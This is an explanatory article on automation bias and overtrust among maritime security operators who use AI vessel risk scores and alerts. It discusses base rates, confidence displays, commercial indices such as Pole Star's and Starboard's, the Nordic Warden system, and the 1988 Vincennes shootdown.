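# Automation bias and overtrust in AI risk flags for maritime security operators

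## The operator, the display and the ways trust goes wrong

Automation bias means relying on a computer system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself, so that a person follows the system's errors or overlooks what it misses. Psychologists did much of the early work on it with flight simulators. It now matters at sea too, because coast guards, navies and port authorities give their watch staff software that scores vessels for risk, raises alerts and sometimes gives a figure for how likely its output is to be right. Researchers have seldom tested working maritime security staff with such flags. Most of the evidence comes from students, naval officers and paid volunteers on simulated tasks, and how much of it applies to working staff depends on how closely each task resembles the job.

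### The job

A maritime security operator watches vessel traffic for threats such as sabotage, smuggling or attack and decides what to investigate. One operator may have several hundred tracks on the screen, each showing the positions that sensors have collected for one vessel. Many tracks come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio broadcast by which ships report their identity, position, course and speed. Crews can switch AIS off, enter wrong details or broadcast a false position, and many small boats do not carry it. Radar fills some of the gaps but does not identify vessels. Cameras, patrol aircraft and satellites add detail for a few vessels at a time, often late.

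Nearly all of these vessels are harmless, and behaviour that might point to a threat usually has an ordinary explanation. A ship that slows down over a seabed cable may be waiting for a berth, and one that vanishes from AIS may have sailed out of range of the receiver. When a track looks odd, the operator can ignore it, keep watching it, call the ship by radio or send a patrol, and each step takes more time and resources than the one before. A patrol boat sent to one vessel is not available for another, and an operator who spends ten minutes on one track has less time for the rest.

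### Four things a screen may show

A highlight, the simplest aid, is a ring or brighter symbol that draws the eye to a vessel without grading it. A threat level, assigned by either the system or the operator, puts the vessel in a named or coloured category, such as friendly, uncertain or suspect. A risk score is a number that ranks how much attention the vessel deserves. A risk gradient is any display that shows risk in more than two steps, by colour, shading, rank or number, however the developer produced the steps.

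A confidence flag shows how likely the system's own output is to be right, not how dangerous the vessel is. The experimental paper *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) treats confidence as the system's prediction of its own accuracy in each case, and distinguishes it from transparency and from warnings about conditions, which designers often show beside it. Transparency means displaying what the system is doing and why, for instance in a line explaining that a vessel has crossed the same cable three times at low speed. A warning about conditions, such as fog or a poor radar return, concerns one input, and the operator still has to work out how much less reliable the advice is as a result.

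The screen should show danger and confidence separately, as an invented case illustrates. At two in the morning, a cargo ship slows to three knots near a power cable. Its AIS signal has dropped out twice, and the length it broadcasts does not match the radar return. The system gives it a risk score of 80 out of 100, with 30% confidence. This "high risk, low confidence" rating means the threat is serious if the system is right, but the system may well be wrong. The operator's best response is to get more information quickly by calling the ship, pointing a camera at it, asking the neighbouring station what it has, and perhaps moving a patrol boat closer without yet committing it.

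Forty minutes later, the master has reported an engine fault, the AIS signal is steady, the camera shows the anchor in its housing and a tug is on its way. The score is now 25, with 96% confidence. Low risk with high confidence calls for only a routine watch. But if the display combined risk and confidence into a single number by multiplying them, the result would be 24 both times (80 × 0.30 and 25 × 0.96), and the ship would stay the same colour from two o'clock until twenty to three.

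A low risk score with low confidence is the combination most likely to mislead operators. A boat without AIS may get a low score only because the system has little data on it. On a screen without confidence flags, it looks the same as a vessel that scored low on good evidence.

### Following errors and sharing omissions

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka divided the effects of automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows an incorrect automated directive or warning without verifying it. For example, an operator sends a patrol after a fishing boat because its symbol turned red, although the track on the same screen shows it hauling nets. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In an example from Alberdi et al. (2009) that is close to maritime work, a computer tool highlights targets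 on a radar screen but leaves one out, and an experienced operator misses a target he would have found without the tool.

Commission errors can happen in several ways that call for different design remedies. An operator may never open the track history, may open it but explain away what does not fit the flag, or may look at the contradicting detail without taking it in. A button that forces the operator to open the history addresses only the first of these.

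The usual explanation for a missed target is complacency, meaning that the operator watches the automated part of the job less closely than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, and proposed a single account based on attention. In their review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This is the case on most watches in an operations room, where the operator has to handle the telephone, the radio and the log as well as watch the screen. An operator who looks first where the aid points, because there is no time to look everywhere, may miss an unflagged vessel without being lazy.

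Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They identify false alarms as the most common cause of disuse. They use "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Watch staff whose main duty has become clearing a queue of flags would be a maritime example. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice, both of which researchers can count in experiments.

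### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, what the operator does with the system's output. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See's maritime example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of distrust comes from paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

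Trust calibration is the match between trust and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See add three finer terms that apply well to vessel flags. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. An operator who trusts a 60% reliable system and a 95% reliable system almost equally has poor resolution. Functional specificity is trust in particular parts of a system. For example, an operator may trust its detection of AIS gaps but doubt its inferences about smuggling. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, such as by falling when heavy rain degrades the radar. An operator with the right average level of trust can still trust the system about the wrong vessels, which a confidence flag is meant to prevent.

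Researchers have to measure trust and reliance separately because either can change without the other. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but not do so because they lack the time or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence and workload also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Questionnaire scores can even predict the opposite of what people do. In one experiment that Lee and See review, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%.

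*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) provides the clearest figures on the gap between rated trust and behaviour. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an imperfect detector searched photographs from simulated drones for a person. They could view only one task at a time, so they lost points on the joystick task when they checked the photographs. All of them used the same detector, but each of three groups was told its accuracy as a different statistic. In the half of the trials where the detector was less reliable, two groups gave an average trust rating of 53 out of 100. When the detector gave no alert, one of these groups left the photographs unchecked 84% of the time and the other 47%. The third group gave the highest average rating, 59, but left them unchecked least often, 38% of the time. The groups' behaviour differed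 by a statistically significant amount, but their trust ratings did not. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a single sliding scale may not be sensitive enough to detect differences in trust, which is another reason to record what people do.

Their experiment also separates two kinds of reliance. The first, compliance, is acting on a flag; Du and colleagues counted it only when the participant reported a threat without checking the photographs. The second is treating an unflagged vessel as safe. Du and colleagues call only this second kind "reliance", a narrower use of the word than Lee and See's. An operator may check flags carefully but accept the absence of a flag too readily, or the reverse. The information that Du and colleagues varied changed behaviour only when the detector raised no flag.

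### The base rate, and what "90%" means

Suppose that 2,000 vessels pass through an area in a month and 20 of them are real threats. The base rate, the share of all vessels that are real threats before the operator sees any flag, is 1%. Suppose also that the system flags 90% of the threats and 5% of the harmless vessels. It then raises 18 true flags and misses 2 threats. Of the 1,980 harmless vessels it flags 99. The operator receives 117 flags, of which 18 are right, or about 15%. That share is the positive predictive value, and Bayes' rule gives it directly:

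P(threat | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Catching more threats would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the system caught all 20 threats, only 20 of its 119 flags (17%) would be correct. At the original hit rate, the share of harmless vessels flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct. If only 2 of the 2,000 vessels were threats and the system still flagged 5% of harmless vessels, fewer than 2 in 100 flags would be correct.

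An operator who hears that the system is "90% accurate" will probably think that nine flags in ten are right. This confuses the chance that the system flags a threat with the chance that a flagged vessel is a threat. Another operator may take the figure as the share of all vessels that the system classifies correctly. That share is 95% here, but it is a poor guide, because a system that never raised a flag would classify 99% of vessels correctly. If "90%" appears beside a single ship, an operator could also mistake it for a risk score or a confidence flag.

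Du and colleagues described their detector with the five percentages below. The last two columns show the detector's more reliable version alongside the 2,000 vessels.

| Percentage | What it measures | Du and colleagues, 30% base rate | 2,000 vessels, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of threats that get a flag | 93% | 90% |
| Correct rejection rate | Share of harmless cases that get no flag | 89% | 95% |
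| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that are right | 78% | 15% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged cases that are harmless | 97% | 99.9% |
| Overall success | Share of all cases that the system gets right | 90% | 95% |

The two systems have similar hit rates and correct rejection rates, yet most flags from one are right and most from the other are wrong, almost entirely because their base rates differ. Du and colleagues illustrate this with an airport detector that is right 95% of the time about both threats and harmless bags. If 1% of the luggage contains threats, only 16% of the detector's alarms are true.

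Students who learned the hit and correct rejection rates had lower combined scores than students who learned either the predictive values or the overall success rate, although all of them had practised calculating their own statistic until they got it right. The first group found the person in the photographs about as accurately as the others did, but scored lower on the joystick task because they kept leaving it to make unnecessary checks. In an operations room, such checks would take attention away from other tracks. However, the participants were students working through ten-second trials, almost a third of which contained a threat, and those conditions are very different from a night watch.

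Rare threats also push operators towards disuse. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that when a dangerous condition is rare, even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold usually has a low positive predictive value, and operators often respond to its warnings slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate when balancing false alarms against misses. One response is to split flags into tiers of likelihood.

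The same arithmetic has the opposite effect on trust when a vessel is not flagged. In the example, only 2 of the 1,883 unflagged vessels are threats, so an operator can ignore unflagged traffic for weeks without seeing a reason to regret it. The same operator can therefore come to distrust flags and put too much trust in their absence, and a questionnaire with only one item for trust would average the two.

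### Telling overreliance from a reasonable bet

Following advice that proves wrong is not in itself a bias. With 15% of flags correct, about 85 of every 100 patrols sent to flagged vessels would be wasted. Sending a patrol to every flagged vessel would still be the right policy if a patrol reliably stopped the threat and the harm it prevented outweighed the cost of about six and a half patrols. It is also not a bias to follow a system that is right more often than the operator when there is no time to check. The operator will repeat some of the system's errors but make fewer errors overall. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) ask why people with a superior aid do not always follow it. Part of their answer is that people differ in their general readiness to trust, so some rely on an aid less than they should and others stop looking at the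 raw data.

To demonstrate overreliance, a researcher must show that the aid made people perform worse. The test compares people who had the aid with people who worked without it, on the same set of cases that the system gets wrong. If the aided group does worse, the aid has displaced judgement the operators would otherwise have used. If both groups do equally badly, the difficulty of the cases explains the errors.

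Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. It reports that the aided volunteers' response rates were far lower than those of volunteers who had only their instruments. The abstract of *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general inattention, because participants faced exactly the same events with and without it. The study also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error.

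That last result is a reason to look also at the cases the system gets right. In an imagined exercise with 100 vessels, the system is right about 90. Operators without it judge 70 correctly, including 7 of the 10 that the system gets wrong. Operators with it judge 85 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 correctly, for a total of 89. The fall from 7 to 4 is overreliance, which is serious if the ten include a saboteur, but the aid still raises the total by 19. For this reason, Patton and colleagues recommend comparing the team with both the human alone and the automation alone, and note that the team usually performs somewhere between the two. In the imagined exercise, the team judges one fewer vessel correctly than the system alone.

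Many experiments on displays have no unaided group, so they cannot show whether a display leaves people worse off than no aid, only whether it leads them to accept more wrong advice than another display does. Studies also need to report how often people accept correct advice, because a display that raises acceptance of correct and wrong advice by the same amount has made people more willing to accept advice in general without helping them tell which advice is wrong. Laboratory systems also have to fail often enough for researchers to count the failures. Participants who meet an error every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than an operator whose system last missed a threat months ago.

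## How vessel risk scores and alert levels are made and shown

To score a vessel, the software first builds a track. It collects AIS reports from land and satellite receivers, adds radar contacts and images where it has them, and joins the points that seem to belong to one ship. It then looks for events on the track, such as a gap or a long stop, and adds information about the ship from registers and sanctions lists. Finally, it combines all this into a number, a colour or an alert. Detail is lost at every stage, so an operator who sees only the final colour has little information to judge whether it is wrong.

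### From a track to an event

Many detectors flag departures from a model of normal traffic. Developers can build such a model because ships move fairly predictably, especially in confined waters, and physics and regulations limit what they can do. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds of abnormal behaviour that AIS data can reveal: leaving the expected route, unexpected activity, late arrival in port, a close approach between two vessels, and entry into a forbidden zone. Any of these may point to an accident or a crime.

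A flag of this sort means the behaviour is unusual. Suppose cargo ships normally take an hour to cross a stretch of cable and one takes four. The software can compare that crossing with thousands of others to show that it is almost certainly rare. But there are very few confirmed cases of sabotage to compare it with, so the evidence that the ship is a threat is much weaker. If the screen shows "99%" beside the track, the figure may mean only that 99% of ships cross faster, but an operator could easily misread it as the chance of sabotage.

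Each kind of event needs its own rule. For a gap in AIS, the developer has to decide how long a silence must last to count and whether a receiver should have picked up the ship there. For loitering, the rule sets a speed, an area and a time. A satellite radar image shows a ship as a bright spot without a name, and the software searches for an AIS track that places a vessel there when the image was taken. If it finds none, it marks the spot as a "dark" vessel. The operator then has a position and a rough size, but no ownership record or port history to score.

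False positions are harder to detect because the data look complete. AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them. *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, surveys the system's weaknesses and ways to reduce them. One check is whether a reported position is within range of the receiver that supplied it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes vessels that appeared far beyond the roughly 60 miles that an antenna on land can cover. The boats belonged to simulated sailing races, whose organiser had fed invented positions into a public AIS site. That site passed its data on to other providers, so an operator who looked up one of these boats in a second product might have found the same false position and taken it for confirmation.

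Even a position that is certainly false may have an innocent cause. US authorities intercepted the tanker *Skipper* on 10 December 2025 and declared it stateless because it had falsely claimed the flag of Guyana. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) confirms three episodes of falsified positions in the ship's track for 2025. The analysts attributed a brief disturbance on 5 July to outside interference with satellite navigation, but judged the false positions in the Persian Gulf from 5 to 9 July very likely deliberate. A detector that only counts impossible positions would treat both alike, but an operator deciding whether to send a patrol needs to know the difference.

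### What a gap in the data means

When a ship stops transmitting, the gap may be a sign of wrongdoing, but it also leaves the software with less data. The gap can therefore justify both raising the risk score and lowering confidence in it, and products differ in which they do.

Pole Star Global, a maritime intelligence company, treats gaps in a vessel's AIS transmissions as risk. Its Maritime Transparency Index lowers the vessel's rating according to the number and total length of these gaps. In *Shadow Fleet Strikes*, the company's chief data officer, Khan, describes two tankers and reports that one, the *Virat*, had 50 gaps averaging more than 54 hours, or over 110 days in total. The index also gave the ship 1.75 out of 5 for reporting because it sent no AIS signals during the observation periods, which Khan interprets as a deliberate effort to avoid detection.

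Starboard, a vessel-monitoring product, flags ships that have gone a long time without visiting a port. Lehmann's *How it works* explains that Starboard calculates this indicator only for vessels that have a recorded port visit and have reported on AIS for at least 10% of their latest journey. The condition is sensible, because nobody can measure a journey that hardly appears in the data. But it also means a ship that doesn't report for 95% of a year-long journey gets no time-at-sea flag, while one that reports throughout gets a red flag. An operator who takes the missing flag as reassurance makes an error of omission, which is more likely with ships that hide more of their journey.

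Neither way of treating AIS silence is right everywhere. After fighting between the United States and Iran began in late February 2026, jamming and false AIS signals affected many ships around the Strait of Hormuz, and many innocent crews switched off their AIS for safety. The law firm HFW describes the resulting records as indistinguishable from those of ships evading sanctions. A rule that treats silence as a sign of wrongdoing would have worsened the ratings of all these ships at once. An operator could allow for this if the display showed that most ships in the area had gone silent in the same week, but separate scores for each ship hide that pattern.

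There are also too many gaps to raise an alert for each one. The trade news site ExecutiveBiz reports an analysis by two Pole Star staff, Dimitra Sotirchos and Dorina Jordanov, who counted 266,119 AIS gaps between January and May 2026, or about 1,760 a day. Roughly one in eight (33,045) lasted more than a week. They also counted 280,123 incidents of false broadcasting in their data. In 195,200 of these, a vessel broadcast a fixed false location, and in 74,313 it sent an invalid or implausible identity number. The daily count averaged below 200 between 2022 and mid-2024 but regularly passed 400 by 2026. With a threshold set in 2023, operators would now see at least twice as many flags of this kind, even if the share of ships that pose a threat had not changed.

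### Commercial indices

The Maritime Transparency Index runs from 0, which the company labels "Hard Dark", to 5, "Transparent". This is the reverse of a risk score, on which a high number calls for attention, so an operator who moves between the two has to remember which way each one runs. Ship Management International's *Pole Star Global launches Maritime Transparency Index* describes three parts:

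- A vessel score covers the ship's age, changes of owner and flag, sanctions history, port detentions and recorded deficiencies.
- A position score covers the number and length of reporting gaps and the number of false-position events.
- A voyage score covers port calls, time in port, transfers between ships at sea, slow steaming, unexplained delays and the risk of the areas visited.

Most of these inputs describe a ship's past, which makes them more useful to a port inspector choosing which ships to board next week than to someone watching a ship slow down over a cable. A well-run ship with a clean record would keep a good rating even while its anchor dragged along the seabed. The age of the score matters too. At its launch the index analysed more than 40,000 vessels every quarter, while Pole Star Global's product page, *Maritime Transparency Index*, describes automated scoring from live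 AIS and ownership data. An operator needs to know which parts of the score date from today and which from last month.

The product page also lists ownership and control chains, border security and emissions as features still in development. A change of owner can therefore lower a ship's rating before the index can trace who controls the ship. The page cautions that a low score "isn't always negative", since it reflects a vessel's operational profile and exposure. Port inspectors can easily overlook that caution, since the launch notice recommends that they concentrate on vessels with low scores.

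ExecutiveBiz relays an analysis of 102,075 vessels, of which 1,913 (1.9%) were rated High or Very High risk. Sotirchos and Jordanov argue that the US Coast Guard could use such ratings to direct inspections instead of working through the compliant majority on fixed schedules. The figure is the product's own output and does not show how many of the 1,913, or of the other 100,162, were real threats. Counting those would first require a definition of "threat", because evading sanctions, smuggling and cutting a cable are different acts, and a single rating cannot detect them all equally well.

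High-risk ratings are probably not spread evenly over the map. Oil tankers had the lowest average score of any vessel class, 3.44, followed by chemical tankers at 3.48. An operator watching a tanker route would probably see far more red than 1.9%, and if red covers much of the screen, it no longer helps the operator choose between vessels. General cargo ships had the most AIS gaps, 56,241, but not the lowest scores. These counts depend on how many ships of each class there are, so they do not show that a cargo ship is more likely than a tanker to have a gap.

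Khan comes closest to claiming that the index is accurate when discussing the *Virat* and the *Kairos*, two tankers that Ukrainian naval drones disabled off the Turkish coast on 28 November 2025. The index had given them 2.75 and 2.53, against an average of 4.20 for crude oil tankers, and Khan presents this as a successful prediction made weeks earlier. The inputs are informative. The *Virat* had changed its name 20 times, and the *Kairos* had changed its name 13 times and made five transfers in sensitive zones. But the index rates how open a ship is about itself, not how likely others are to attack it. The United States, the European Union and Britain had all sanctioned both ships before the attack, so a plain sanctions list would also have picked them out. Khan chose the two cases after the event and doesn't count the equally low-scoring tankers that sailed on unharmed or the attacked ships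 with good scores. Without those counts, readers can't tell how often a low score is followed by trouble, though such a vivid success can easily raise an operator's trust.

The two averages may not be comparable, because Khan's 4.20 is for crude oil tankers and the later 3.44 is for all oil tankers. If the scale has shifted, however, a ship that scores 2.75 has gone from 1.45 points below average to 0.69 below without doing anything different. People who work with a score for months learn what value is normal, so they need to be told when the normal value changes.

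Starboard instead displays separate indicators, each with a colour, and lets the user open one to see why the vessel received it. Lehmann gives the rules, most of which fit in a small table.

| Indicator | Yellow (low risk) | Orange (medium risk) | Red (high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at sea | Over 90 days | Over 180 days | Over 1 year |
| Lists of illegal fishing vessels | Closely linked to a listed vessel | Listed in the past | Listed now |
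| Vessel age | 15–24 years | 25–34 years | Over 35 years |
| Transfer of cargo or catch on the high seas | – | One or more since the last port call | – |
| AIS details differ from the official register | Significant difference | – | – |

Published thresholds let an operator work out why a colour appeared and when to disregard it. Starboard's developers based the time-at-sea steps on typical behaviour. On average, 90% of vessels visit a port within 90 days, so yellow marks the roughly 10% that take longest to visit one and indicates that the behaviour is unusual. Lehmann also gives innocent explanations next to some of the rules. A mismatch between AIS and the register may come from a typing error, a faulty transmitter or an attempt to mislead, and a ship that appears to have been at sea for a long time may simply not report on AIS when it visits port.

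The colours are harder to defend for security work. A 36-year-old freighter with genuine papers gets a red mark for its age, the same colour as a ship currently on an illegal fishing list. A ship that broadcasts another vessel's identity gets yellow, although that is probably the most important indicator in the table for a watch guarding a pipeline. The steps can also make a small difference look large, as when a ship turns from yellow to orange on reaching 25 years. The underlying lists also go out of date. Lehmann's page gives June 2023 as the last retrieval date for the illegal fishing list and June 2024 for the EU's warnings to flag states. Users can find such problems only by opening the indicator.

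### Nordic Warden

Governments run such systems too. After Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, was damaged on Christmas Day 2024, the Finnish authorities suggested that a tanker from Russia's "shadow fleet", which it uses to get round international sanctions, might have caused the damage. In January 2025 Britain announced that the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European nations, had activated a warning system called Nordic Warden. The Joint Expeditionary Force (2024) had already used that name in June 2024 for a month of sea and air activity to protect undersea infrastructure, from Norway's western approaches to the Baltic, and staff first tried out the system that summer.

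The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* describes a system that watches 22 areas of interest, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea, the Kattegat and the Baltic. When a vessel enters one, the software uses AI to combine AIS with other data and calculates the risk the vessel poses. Staff have also registered particular shadow-fleet ships in the system to follow them closely. If the software finds a potential risk, it tracks the ship in real time and immediately sends a warning to the ten Joint Expeditionary Force nations and NATO. Personnel from all ten nations work together at the headquarters in Northwood, near London.

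Each of these steps can affect what an operator relies on. A ship on the register draws attention before it has done anything, which may be justified because its past is evidence. But if operators come to think of the threat as a known set of tankers, they may look less hard at other ships. The British defence secretary, John Healey, described the system as protection against extreme negligence as well as sabotage, and carelessness would not put an ordinary freighter on a list of sanctions evaders. The boundaries of the 22 areas could have a similar effect, because a ship just outside one has no score, and operators could easily read a missing score as a low one.

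Sharing a warning widely helps because the nearest patrol boat may belong to another country. But when watch officers in three countries all call about the same ship, each may take the others' concern as support for their own, although all three are reacting to one calculation. Sending the reasons along with the warning would let the receiving station check them against its own radar. The government's announcement does not describe what the recipients see, whether the risk is graded, or whether a confidence flag comes with it, and it gives no figures for accuracy, false alarms or missed ships. Healey presented the system as a way to watch large areas of sea with comparatively few resources, which is when operators have the least time to check a flag.

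The European Union has funded research in the same field. Its AI-ARC project worked on a virtual control room for Arctic waters, and VIGIMARE deals with surveillance around submarine cables and pipelines. Because both are research projects, their developers can test displays with coast guard staff before anyone relies on them on watch.

### Capping an alert when the data are poor

PortGuard-AIS, a system that Miller and Durlik described in 2026, limits its own alerts when the data behind them are weak. It scores a group of ships by looking at them in pairs:

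Risk = 0.45 × (riskiest pair) + 0.30 × (mean of the three riskiest pairs) + 0.25 × (connections within the group)

The result places the situation in one of four levels: SAFE, WATCH, WARNING or CRITICAL.

In an invented example on a scale of 0 to 100, the three riskiest pairs score 80, 50 and 35, with a mean of 55, and the connections score 40. The risk is 0.45 × 80 + 0.30 × 55 + 0.25 × 40 = 36 + 16.5 + 10 = 62.5. With invented cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75 between alert levels, the screen would show WARNING.

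The riskiest pair counts for more than 45% of the score because it is also one of the three pairs in the mean. Its full weight is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, and here it supplies 44 of the 62.5 points. This makes sense for safety, since an average over many harmless pairs could hide one dangerous encounter, but it also makes the alert depend on two tracks. Suppose one ship in the riskiest pair is a false AIS track that appears in no other high-scoring pair, and the next pair after the top three scores 20. Without the false ship, the risk is 0.45 × 50 + 0.30 × 35 + 0.25 × 40 = 43, if the connections stay the same, and the level drops to WATCH.

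Quite different situations can also get similar scores. Three pairs at 50 each, in a group whose connections score 90, give 22.5 + 15 + 22.5 = 60, again a WARNING. In the first case an operator should probably look at two particular ships, and in the second at the whole group. Both cases show WARNING on the screen, so the operator needs to see which part of the sum produced it.

When the data are poor, PortGuard-AIS can cap the alert, ask for human verification or withdraw the automated statement. With a cap at WATCH, the situation that scored 62.5 would appear as WATCH if the positions of the two main ships were several minutes old. This prevents the software from raising an alarm on weak evidence, but the operator then sees the same word for a serious situation with bad data and a mild one with good data. The same problem occurs when a display multiplies risk by confidence. A line such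 as "WARNING, held at WATCH because positions are six minutes old" would let the operator distinguish the two situations.

A request for verification keeps the operator aware of the danger and gives them something to do, but it works only if they have the means and time to check. If the request appears for every second alert on a foggy night, operators may start clicking to confirm out of habit, and the log will then record checks that didn't happen. A good request would name the doubtful item, such as a ship's position, and include the camera image or radar return that could resolve the doubt.

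When the software has almost no evidence, withdrawing the assessment is the least misleading option, provided the screen makes the withdrawal obvious. If the colour merely disappears, the group looks like any other unflagged traffic, so "No assessment" needs its own mark that operators cannot confuse with SAFE.

All three responses have a weakness in security work that they don't have in collision prevention, because a smuggler, unlike a crew trying to avoid a collision, has reason to broadcast bad data. If poor data always lower the alert, a smuggler can lower it by switching off the transmitter. Designers could address this by giving a sudden loss of data its own alert, while still limiting what the software claims about the ship's intentions.

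Miller and Durlik tested the system in simulations, without operators. Such tests can show whether the caps and withdrawals come on when they should, but not whether a capped alert makes people check more carefully or learn to ignore WATCH. Researchers have so far studied those effects mostly with other kinds of graded alarm.

### What vendors and agencies publish

To find out whether operators rely too much on a score in service, an agency would have to log, for each flag, whether the operator opened the track before acting, what they decided and what the ship turned out to be doing. It would also need independent checks on a sample of unflagged vessels to find threats that both the software and the operator had missed.

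The agencies and vendors above publish information about their systems, but none of it measures how operators respond to scores or alerts. The British government lists the areas Nordic Warden covers, the data it uses and who receives its warnings. Pole Star publishes the inputs to its index, counts of gaps and ratings, and accounts of individual ships. Starboard publishes its thresholds. All of this helps buyers understand the products, and thresholds in particular help operators question them.

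Vendors do make claims about decisions. Pole Star Global offers defence customers "faster, higher-confidence decisions", and when the index came out Khan told Ship Management International that work which once took hours now takes seconds. Speed helps a small watch. But some of those hours went into comparing sources and looking for innocent explanations, and if neither the operator nor the software now does this, the time is saved by checking less. The confidence in Pole Star's phrase is also the customer's, which a display can raise without making the output more likely to be right.

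Figures from real use are available for ships' crews. Shipping Australia (2026) summarises a report on Orca AI, a system that helps bridge teams keep track of surrounding traffic. Crews used it more in congested waters, and serious close encounters fell by 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and by 18% in the China Sea and the Sea of Japan. Greater use in heavy traffic could mean that crews relied on the system where it was most helpful, or that busy crews had stopped checking it. The fall in close encounters suggests that the overall effect was good, but it does not show what crews did when the system was wrong. Bridge teams also find out quickly whether the other ship passes clear, whereas a security operator who lets a suspicious vessel go may never find out what it was doing.

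### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Vessel risk scoring is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but some maritime systems could still qualify because of what they do. Software that assesses the risk posed by people trying to enter the EU, or detects people on small boats for border control, may fall under migration and border management. A tool that helps police judge whether a particular person is likely to offend may fall under law enforcement. A system that guards a power cable might count as a safety component in the supply of electricity, though this is less certain. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security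 purposes, so it would not normally cover a navy's threat display, but it could cover the same software if a coast guard used it for border control. The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even once the duties apply, Article 14 will not settle which display works. A provider could meet the wording about awareness with a training slide, and an operator who is aware of the bias may still not check a vessel's track history during a night shift.

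## Naval officers with a display that dims low-threat aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Navy's newest combat system, Aegis, which links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, so the case looks like automation bias. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1988) that month blamed Aegis and claimed that it "failed to make the right decision" the first time it mattered.

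But Aegis did not determine what the aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify a type of aircraft. His comment accompanies the U.S. Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had the ship's data tapes and could compare the system's second-by-second record with the crew's recollections.

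### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending in the last minute; several people recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III, code 6760, for the whole flight | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
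| Course | Inside its airway, just over 3 nautical miles from the centre line | Leaving the route and moving into an attack position |

A transponder is a radio that answers a query with a code. Any aircraft may reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The officer who identified contacts had a separate readout for these replies that covered one patch of sky at a time. He selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the readout stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas, which was both a military and a civilian airfield. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that morning, and Fogarty thought a Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

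The officer announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and a colleague attached the tag "F-14" to its track on the large shared screen. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that entering the tag in the system created "a positive, authoritative identification". The screen now showed one man's mistaken inference alongside radar data. People can overtrust a tag like this even though no automation produced it.

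The altitude error is harder to blame on the equipment. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, while the readout at his station would have shown it climbing. The crew's own radio warnings to the aircraft correctly gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The captain's air warfare adviser had a readout directly in front of him but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He said of the men who gave it, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain, William Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and left the readouts to operators he considered better trained to use them.

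Navy medical staff suggested that stress and "scenario fulfilment" explained the false reports. Once the petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought he might have confused range with altitude, because the range really was falling.

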